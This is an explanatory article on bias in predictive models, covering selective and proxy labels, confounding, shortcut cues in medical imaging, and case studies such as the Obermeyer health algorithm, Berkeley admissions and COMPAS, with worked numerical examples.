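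Checking a lender's own decisions using only approved borrowers is even less informative. Everyone in such data has a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group, however unfair the lender was. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, note this and analyse what happens when the lender instead uses a model to predict the missing outcomes. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, and let e be the average prediction error for those people (the predicted repayment rate minus the true one). If the gap is group B's repayment rate minus group A's, then:

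apparent gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

Suppose the predictions are 10 percentage points too low for refused applicants in both groups, and the bank refuses 60% of group B and 20% of group A. The second term is 0.6 × (−10) − 0.2 × (−10) = −4, so group B looks 4 points worse relative to group A than it is. The same error in both groups produces a false disparity because the bank relies on predictions for a larger share of group B.

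### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

The label can also be wrong when every outcome is recorded. In the following invented example, two groups of 100 patients are equally ill, but group B's care costs 25% less at every level of illness, perhaps because its members find it harder to get to a doctor.

| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Yearly cost per patient, group A | Yearly cost per patient, group B |
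|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 20 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | 30 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 1 | 40 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

A hospital has 40 places in a programme for its sickest patients and gives them to those a model predicts will cost the most. At a predicted cost of $6,000, a patient from group A has three conditions and one from group B has four. The model selects 30 people from group A and 10 from group B, whereas ranking by the number of conditions would give each group 20 places. Among patients with four conditions, everyone in group A gets a place and no one in group B does. The model already predicts cost perfectly, so data on a million more patients would give the same result.

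*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such algorithms to about 200 million people in the US each year.

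The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors to consider for enrolment. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

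To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, work, childcare, patients' mistrust and discrimination by doctors. They cite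 a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

The researchers then trained three new models, changing only the label. The table gives results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
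|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the proportion of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer to predict costs. For a programme that aims to prevent emergencies, though, avoidable costs would be a better target than total costs.

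Doctors had the final say over enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, features and training process and used no special fairness method.

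This is some of the strongest evidence that an unfair disparity can come from a measurement problem. But it counts against the strong form of the data argument, because the cost records were accurate and the mistake was a design choice about what to predict. The replacement label is also imperfect. People who see doctors less often get fewer diagnoses, so counting recorded conditions may understate how ill Black patients are. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings, though, make it unlikely that the gap comes from how doctors record diagnoses.

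The 2024 consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* use healthcare cost as an example of a proxy for need and call for dataset creators to flag labels at high risk of bias. In a June 2026 podcast interview, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since his study.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

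Courts and police departments use arrests as a label because they cannot observe every crime. The chance that a person gets arrested for an offence is roughly:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

Suppose 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police catch 60% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second, so the arrest rates are 6% and 2%. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will rate people in the first as three times as risky, although they are no more likely to offend. Leaving neighbourhood out would make the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* therefore challenges the common view that developers should give a model all the data they have.

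Predictive policing can add a feedback loop, because the predictions influence where police look for crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols made 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second. If the police divide 100 new patrols in the same proportion and each patrol makes one arrest, they will again record 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second, which will seem to confirm the false prediction that the first district has more crime. If they instead send all 100 patrols to the first district, the total arrests will be 160 and 40.

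Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process with an urn in which each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of two districts. Each day, the police draw a ball, patrol its district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they also add another ball for that district. Let s be the first district's share of the balls, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each district. On average, new balls arrive in this ratio:

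sλ₁ : (1 − s)λ₂

If λ₁ is even slightly larger than λ₂, this ratio is larger than s : (1 − s), so the first district's share tends to grow. In the long run it approaches 100%, and almost every patrol goes to a district that may have only slightly more crime. To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose a form of inverse-probability weighting. The police keep each discovery with a probability inversely proportional to their chance of patrolling that district. The factors s and 1 − s then cancel, and new balls arrive in the correct ratio, λ₁ : λ₂.

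In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated a real predictive policing algorithm using drug crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated that it would target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. According to Kallus and Zhou's summary, the algorithm would perpetuate existing disparities in enforcement.

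Drug offences are close to a worst case, however, because police discover most of them without a report from the public. Victims usually report burglaries and car thefts, so those records depend less on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback loop but does not eliminate it.

Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised experiment in Los Angeles that compared patrol areas chosen by an algorithm with areas chosen by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial composition of arrests, which suggests that the algorithm did not make disparities much worse during the experiment. Both methods could still have been unfair, since both could have sent too many officers to the same neighbourhoods. A feedback loop might also take longer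 to develop. The mathematical argument for the loop is sound when police discover the crimes themselves, but the size of the effect in practice remains uncertain.

### Checking the labels

The simplest check is to compare a second label across groups with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal risk scores. The second label is most useful if its errors have different causes from the first label's errors. Convictions are a poor second label for arrests because they usually begin with an arrest. Surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered do not depend on the police in this way, though people may forget or lie.

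An organisation can also audit its labels by drawing a random sample from each group, measuring the outcome as carefully as it can and calculating how often the recorded label is wrong. A hospital might ask several specialists to re-read X-rays without knowing the original diagnosis or the patient's group. Even random labelling mistakes can make a model look less accurate for one group than another when it isn't. If 10% of one group's yes-or-no labels are wrong, a perfect model will seem only 90% accurate for that group. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* reports a study of standard chest X-ray datasets that found the most label errors among the oldest patients. A model's apparently worse performance for these patients may therefore partly reflect bad labels.

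The most direct remedy for selective labels is to approve at random some cases that the system would normally refuse. Suppose a bank approves 1,000 applicants from group B, of whom 900 repay, and would normally refuse another 1,000. It lends to 50 of those 1,000, chosen at random, and 30 repay. The bank can then estimate that about 600 of the 1,000 would have repaid, so its true positive rate for group B is about 900/1,500, or 60%. It could not have calculated this from its ordinary records. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate among the normally refused applicants runs from about 46% to 74%. Lending to these applicants is also expensive. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the 20 defaults wipe out the profit from the 30 repaid loans and 90 more.

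Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when labels are selective, a system must make some random decisions to avoid making bias worse. Random decisions are easier to justify for small loans than for bail. A court could limit random releases to defendants whose risk is close to the cutoff, or rely on existing differences between lenient and strict judges. Random release would not make arrests a better measure of crime. Even a court that released every defendant and recorded every rearrest would not know how many people in each group had committed crimes.

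## Models that learn from confounded data

A model trained on a hospital's records can be misleading even if the hospital recorded every patient's outcome correctly. The records show what happened under the care that patients received, so a patient whom doctors saved can look like one who was never in danger. A model can also learn accidental patterns in the records, such as a type of camera being common wherever a disease is common.

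### Outcomes that reflect past help

In the 1990s, a research project compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. One model produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the computer scientist Rich Caruana recalls that the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that hospitals probably admitted most of these patients immediately, some to intensive care, and that people with asthma probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner.

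A hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would remove the care that had kept them alive. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but their workings are hard to interpret and could have hidden similar patterns. The team therefore judged them too risky for real patients and used a simpler model.

In a causal graph, the extra care given to pneumonia patients with asthma is a mediator (asthma → faster and more intensive care → survival), and its benefit outweighed the harm from asthma. To decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to know how dangerous pneumonia would be for these patients without that care. Confounding makes this hard to estimate, because the severity of a patient's illness affects both their care and their chance of survival.

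The same problem can create a false difference between groups. In this invented example, 40% of each group would have a bad outcome without help, and help halves the risk. In the past, 90% of group A received help but only 30% of group B did.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Received help | 900 | 300 |
| Bad outcomes among people who received help (20%) | 180 | 60 |
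| Bad outcomes among everyone else (40%) | 40 | 280 |
| All bad outcomes | 220 (22%) | 340 (34%) |

A model trained on these records will rate group B as about 1.5 times as risky as group A, although their needs are equal. If an agency offers help to everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it will help all of group B and nobody in group A. Group A's rate of bad outcomes will then rise to 40% and group B's will fall to 20%, so retraining the model on the new records will move all the help back to group A. Selective labels do not cause this, since the agency knows everyone's outcome.

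### Predicting the risk without help

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose predicting the outcome under a specified decision. Let T be 1 for people who received help and 0 for everyone else, and let Y = 1 stand for a bad outcome. Write Y(0) for the outcome a person would have without help and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Only one of the two ever happens. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the risk for someone with features X under whatever decisions people made in the past. The proposed target is:

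E[Y(0) | X]

This is the probability of a bad outcome if a person with features X gets no help, written P(Y = 1 | X, do(T = 0)), where do(T = 0) means setting the help variable T to 0.

Estimating it from past records requires three assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is Y(1) for people who received help and Y(0) for everyone else, which rules out one person's help changing another person's outcome. Exchangeability means that, among people with the same features, who received help is unrelated to Y(0). Positivity means that everyone had some chance of receiving no help. Together they give:

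E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step uses exchangeability and the second uses consistency. Positivity ensures that the records include people whose data can be used to estimate the last quantity. An analyst can therefore train the model on only the people who received no help. In the example, 40 out of 100 such people in group A had a bad outcome, as did 280 out of 700 in group B, so the estimate is 40% for both groups, which is correct. The estimate is less precise for group A, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 50%, compared with 36% to 44% for group B.

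Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, and it cannot be tested with the data. Suppose caseworkers met all 1,000 people in group A and withheld help from 100 who seemed to be coping well, for reasons they did not write down. Suppose also that 400 of the 1,000 would have had a bad outcome without help. Only 20 of the 100 had one, so the other 380 must be among the 900 who received help, which reduced that number to 190. The recorded rate of bad outcomes is then 21%, and the rate among people who received no help is 20%. The true rate without help is 40%, so in this case the correction makes the estimate slightly worse.

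Coston and colleagues consider the assumption plausible for child welfare hotlines, where the records hold most of what call workers know when they decide. They also tried a simpler remedy, adding the past decision to an ordinary model as a feature, but in simulations this did not properly account for the effects of help.

Y(0) is the outcome if the agency decides not to help. Other researchers instead ask what would have happened if the person had belonged to a different group. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) argues that the answer would be the wrong basis for deciding whether to investigate possible child abuse, even if anyone could calculate it. Coston and colleagues give the example of a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers supported her less than they would have supported a boy. Predicting her result as if she had always been male might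 suggest that she does not need a tutor.

### Testing such a model

Recorded outcomes are also a bad test of a model that predicts Y(0). In the example, a perfect model gives everyone in group A a risk of 40%, but only 22% of them had a bad outcome, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. Testing only on people who received no help avoids this problem, but those people may differ from everyone else in ways that make their outcomes easier or harder to predict.

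Coston and colleagues instead use a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines predictions with inverse-probability weighting. For the average risk without help, the formula is:

(1/n) Σ [ ŝ(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − ŝ(Xᵢ)) / (1 − π(Xᵢ)) ], summed over all n people

Here ŝ(X) is a model's prediction of Y(0), and π(X) is the estimated probability that a person with features X received help. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 30% for everyone in group A, which implies 300 bad outcomes. The 100 people who received no help had 40 bad outcomes, 10 more than predicted. Each of them had a 10% chance of receiving no help and so represents 10 people. The formula therefore adds 10 × 10 = 100 bad outcomes, for a total of 400, or 40%. If the predictions were right but the probabilities wrong, the prediction errors would average zero and the estimate would again be correct. In both cases, the estimate still depends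 on exchangeability.

The researchers tested this approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They trained an ordinary model on all the calls and a second model only on calls that the county had not investigated. Both predicted whether someone would contact the hotline about the child again within six months. The second model performed better in the doubly robust evaluation. It was well calibrated for both Black and white children, while the ordinary model underestimated the risk of both. The ranking was reversed when the models were judged by recorded outcomes, which made the second model seem to overestimate risk. It also looked unfair by this measure, because Black children's cases were more likely to receive an intervention that lowered their risk.

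The doubly robust evaluation shares its assumptions with the model it favours, so Coston and colleagues also compared the models with social workers' later decisions. If the county investigated the half of calls that each model rated riskiest, about the share it was already investigating, the ordinary model would pass over nearly 50% of the cases in which social workers later placed a child outside the home, while the favoured model would pass over 27%. This is useful evidence from outside the models, but it assumes that social workers judge risk well. Research suggesting that the system disproportionately involves Black families gives some reason to doubt that.

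A fairness correction can make a model less fair if it uses recorded outcomes. In a simulation by Coston and colleagues, two groups had the same 40% risk of a bad outcome without help, and help cut that risk by 90%. In one group 71% of people received help, compared with 40% in the other. Among people who would have had a bad outcome without help, the model's average risk score was 0.50 in both groups. After the researchers applied a standard method for equalising error rates in the recorded outcomes, the average score for these people fell to 0.42 in the group that had received more help and 0.36 in the other. An agency that used the adjusted scores would therefore be more likely to overlook people at risk in the group it had already helped less. Kallus and Zhou found a similar effect for selectively recorded outcomes.

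Even a perfect estimate of Y(0) does not determine who should get help. Suppose help would reduce one person's risk from 40% to 20% and another's from 30% to 5%. The first person is at greater risk, but the second would benefit more. Child welfare agencies generally look for the children at greatest risk. A hospital with few places might instead choose the patients who would benefit most, which would require estimating Y(1) too.

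### Cues that have nothing to do with the illness

According to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), a model built to predict people's gender from photos of their eyes relied mainly on mascara. The article also describes a dataset of skin photos from two clinics, one that mostly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and a general practice with far fewer cases. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly put rulers in its photos to track how lesions grew.

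Suppose a specialist clinic and a general clinic each supply 1,000 photos to train a model to detect cancer. At the specialist clinic, 600 photos show cancer and every photo includes a ruler. At the general clinic, 100 show cancer and none includes a ruler. The clinic is a confounder because it determines both whether a photo includes a ruler and how likely it is to show cancer. A model that reports cancer whenever it detects a ruler would correctly classify 600 photos from the specialist clinic and 900 from the general one, an accuracy of 75%. Its accuracy would be the same on new photos from these clinics, so an ordinary test would not expose the problem. The model would miss every cancer in smartphone photos without rulers.

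The ruler can also cause an error gap between groups even if the setting does not change. If the specialist clinic treats 80% of the cancer patients in group A but only 40% of those in group B, a model that relies only on the ruler will detect 80% of group A's cancers and 40% of group B's. A real model would also use features of the lesion, so the gap would usually be smaller.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned such a shortcut. It associated clinicians' pen marks on the skin with cancer and produced 40% more false positives when an image showed them. *Drop the shortcuts* cites research showing that models for detecting COVID-19 may exploit text markers on chest X-rays. It also cites research showing that a model can recognise patients' race from a chest X-ray with exceptional accuracy, so race itself could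 serve as a cue.

### Demographic cues and new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested how far models use such demographic cues. Using various training methods and settings, they trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect three conditions or the absence of disease. They then froze each model's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict patients' age, race and sex from them. The features contained substantial information about all three, though the researchers had not trained the models to predict them.

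The models also missed disease more often in some groups than in others. The gap reached 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Models whose features carried more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

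These correlations are consistent with models using demographic traits as shortcuts, but they do not prove it. The training settings could affect both the information in the features and the error gap, and a model may contain information that it does not use for diagnosis. Group membership can also be medically relevant. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should rely on sex as much as its true causal effect warrants.

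A cue that predicts disease at one hospital may not do so at another. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. In the study, 28.4% of images in one American X-ray collection showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.3% in a Spanish one. A model trained on both could improve its predictions of that condition by recognising which collection an image came from.

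Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairer models in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. The correlation between the error gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative for five of 16 combinations of diagnostic task and demographic attribute, and only weakly positive for three. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with gaps measured by age, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing a model that was fairer in Boston would have worked well elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, with gaps measured by sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

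One reason is that moving a model to a new hospital can change its error rate more for one group than for another. The gap at the new hospital equals the original gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error rate. At Stanford, a model trained there to recognise healthy X-rays declared ill patients healthy at nearly the same rate for men and women, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. Neither the Stanford gap nor the model's overall accuracy would have predicted this.

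A hospital may have to choose a model without data from the places where it will use it. Across 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the least demographic information in its features gave smaller error gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the data the hospital already has. This supports the shortcut explanation, and methods that remove group information during training build on the same idea. Because the result is an average, a hospital would still need to check the model on its own patients.

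Later work suggests that newer models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can diagnose many conditions without separate training for each. Across five chest X-ray datasets from several countries, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, with the largest gaps in combined groups such as Black women. Its gaps were consistently larger than those of board-certified radiologists, so it is unlikely that some groups' images are harder for everyone to read, although they could be harder for a model only. The model's features also contained much more information about race and other traits than radiologists could detect.

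*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reports that fairness-aware training often fails to carry over to data from other sources. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* identifies both demographic cues and traces of particular scanners as shortcuts. An audit limited to demographic cues could therefore miss some causes of a fairness gap.

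### Finding the cues before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have developed G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, and ICT&health reported the paper's publication in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images. Tests with hundreds of trained models confirmed that the earlier method could find nearly invisible cues.

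G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age or camera type, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y, using a quantity called mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. In the two-clinic example, 35% of the photos show cancer, so H(Y) is about 0.93 bits. Knowing whether a photo includes a ruler reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.21 bits. The tool rescales the result so that an attribute perfectly matching the label scores 1.

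A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if it can detect the attribute in its input. Detectability measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the images, notes or other inputs. Cross-validation ensures that the prediction for each record comes from a model that was not trained on that record. The score is the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

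How the tool predicts an attribute such as age depends on the direction of cause and effect. If a disease changes how an image looks and is more common among older people, a model could guess age just by recognising the disease, so the tool predicts age separately among images with the same label. If the inputs cause the outcome, as when disease and injury both cause death, the outcome is a collider. Grouping by it could create a false association, so the tool leaves the label out.

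Drenkow and colleagues first applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 images of skin lesions, with the label recording whether each was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

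The three attributes with the highest scores describe how the images were collected, not the patients. Image height and width probably stand in for the camera or clinic, and they remained detectable after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. An audit limited to race, sex and age would have missed all three attributes. Skin colour scored zero, which means only that it does not help to predict malignancy in this dataset. A model could still perform worse on dark skin if its training data included too few examples.

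The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical notes, which models had to check for stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

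To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the data that any model could easily detect. They varied how closely the mark matched the label during training, then reversed the relationship in a test set. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. For skin images, a mark with the same utility as the riskiest real attributes reduced the AUC by about 0.2, which is a large drop. This is close to a worst case, since real cues are harder to detect and seldom reverse completely in a new hospital.

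G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded, so it would miss the ruler if nobody had noted which photos contained one. Its scores also don't show whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate medical sign. In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive care records, the researchers tested attributes that could affect predictions of death. Missing measurements, ventilator use and drugs such as norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, were among the most detectable. A ventilator is a sign of severe illness, but it is also a treatment, and hospitals may differ in when they use one. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to decide whether the model should rely on ventilator use.

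## Confounding in comparisons between groups

An auditor who finds a difference between groups has to ask whether a third variable explains it. Adjusting for that variable can reveal a disparity, hide one or create a false one, depending on the variable's position in the causal graph.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate departments at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. In a 1975 paper, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues asked whether this was sex discrimination. They found that the gap disappeared when they compared applicants to the same department. Figures for the six largest departments show how this can happen:

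| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 512 (62%) | 108 | 89 (82%) |
| B | 560 | 353 (63%) | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| C | 325 | 120 (37%) | 593 | 202 (34%) |
| D | 417 | 138 (33%) | 375 | 131 (35%) |
| E | 191 | 53 (28%) | 393 | 94 (24%) |
| F | 373 | 22 (6%) | 341 | 24 (7%) |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,198 (45%) | 1,835 | 557 (30%) |

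Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But about half of the men, compared with only 7% of the women, applied to department A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups.

We can adjust for department by applying each department's admission rate for men to the women who applied there. Department A admitted 62% of the men who applied, so at that rate it would have admitted 67 of its 108 female applicants. At the men's rates, all six departments together would have admitted 555 women, and they actually admitted 557. The difference in where men and women applied therefore accounts for the whole gap in these figures.

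Individual departments may still have favoured men or women. Department A admitted 22 more women than the calculation predicts, while C and E together admitted 32 fewer. Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in this kind of average, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*.

Department is a mediator here (sex → department → admission). Adjusting for it removes the path through department choice and tests only whether departments treated the men and women who applied to them differently, which is a narrower question than whether there was discrimination. Bickel and his colleagues attributed the overall gap to social biases that steered women towards departments that were hard to get into. A university also decides how many places each department has, and a department can discourage women from applying. Adjusting for department removes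 these influences from the comparison, so it is the wrong choice for anyone who considers them unfair. Barocas and colleagues criticise the common assumption that only the direct path from sex to admission is unfair.

Even the narrow question is hard to answer. Another statistician, William Kruskal, objected that something unrecorded might affect both department choice and admission, such as an applicant's home state. Preparation for the subject is another possibility. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a department, and 75 of the women but 25 of the men are well prepared. The department admits 80% of the well-prepared men and 60% of the well-prepared women. Among the other applicants, it admits 40% of the men and 20% of the women. It admits 50 men (20 + 30) and 50 women (45 + 5) in total. The overall rates are equal, although women are admitted at a rate 20 percentage points lower than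 equally prepared men.

In this example, choosing the department is also a collider, because sex and preparation both affect it. Women who apply to this department are better prepared than the men who apply, even though women in general might not be better prepared than men.

Bhadane and colleagues therefore developed a test that allows for hidden common causes of department choice and admission. Write G for sex, M for department and D = 1 for admission. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department m:

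max P(M = m, D = 1 | G = g) + max P(M = m, D = 0 | G = g) ≤ 1, with each maximum taken over the two sexes

If everyone had applied to department m, it would have admitted the same share of men and women, provided that sex has no direct effect on admission and the hidden traits are equally common in both groups. The share of either sex that actually applied and was admitted cannot be larger than that. Likewise, the share that applied and was rejected cannot be larger than the share the department would have rejected if everyone had applied. These two hypothetical shares add up to one, so the two maximums cannot add up to more than one.

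The Berkeley data pass this test easily. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million samples of the plausible underlying rates, and none violated the limit. They still call the question of whether Berkeley was fair "undecidable", because passing shows only that some fair process could have produced the data.

The test is also very weak here. The largest total for any of the six departments is 0.32. Even if every department had admitted all its men and rejected all its women, the largest total would have been only 0.44, because no department attracted more than a third of the applicants of either sex. Under a related formula, the direct effect of being a woman on admission to Department A could be anywhere between −84 and +80 percentage points. Hidden causes strong enough to produce such extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires knowledge from outside the table.

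### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In 2016, journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these figures:

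| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest among medium and high scores | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high COMPAS score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe replied that a score meant about the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the score did not exaggerate Black defendants' risk of arrest relative to white defendants'.

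ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly. A new arrest followed for 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Chouldechova's identity shows that when these rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have equal error rates and also mean the same thing for both groups. By Northpointe's standard, that a score should mean the same thing in each group, there was also a problem between men and women. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with high scores had a new arrest, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

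Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the data also wrongly included 998 people. The journalists could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years, but they dropped such people only if they had no new arrest. Removing the 998 lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people with no new arrest. But the share of medium and high scorers with a new arrest falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The mistake therefore had more effect on the argument made by the vendor, Northpointe, which had not noticed it either.

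ProPublica also tested whether factors other than race could explain Black defendants' higher scores. It used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a medium or high score, and controlled for sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45 or over 45), prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and new arrests. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. That figure applies to the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. His estimated chance of such a score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

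Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that three age bands are too crude. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. On the raw scale that COMPAS later converts to 1 to 10, this lowest score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The regression puts both ages in the same band, but age alone makes a 27-year-old's raw score about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old's.

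Suppose a score depends only on exact age, and 50% of defendants aged 25 to 34 get a medium or high score, compared with 20% of those aged 35 to 45. If 70% of Black defendants aged 25 to 45 are under 35, compared with 40% of white defendants, then 41% of the Black defendants and 32% of the white defendants will get a medium or high score. A regression that groups all these ages into one band would attribute the difference to race. Adjusting for age too coarsely can therefore create a false disparity, even though age is not strictly a confounder, since it does not cause race.

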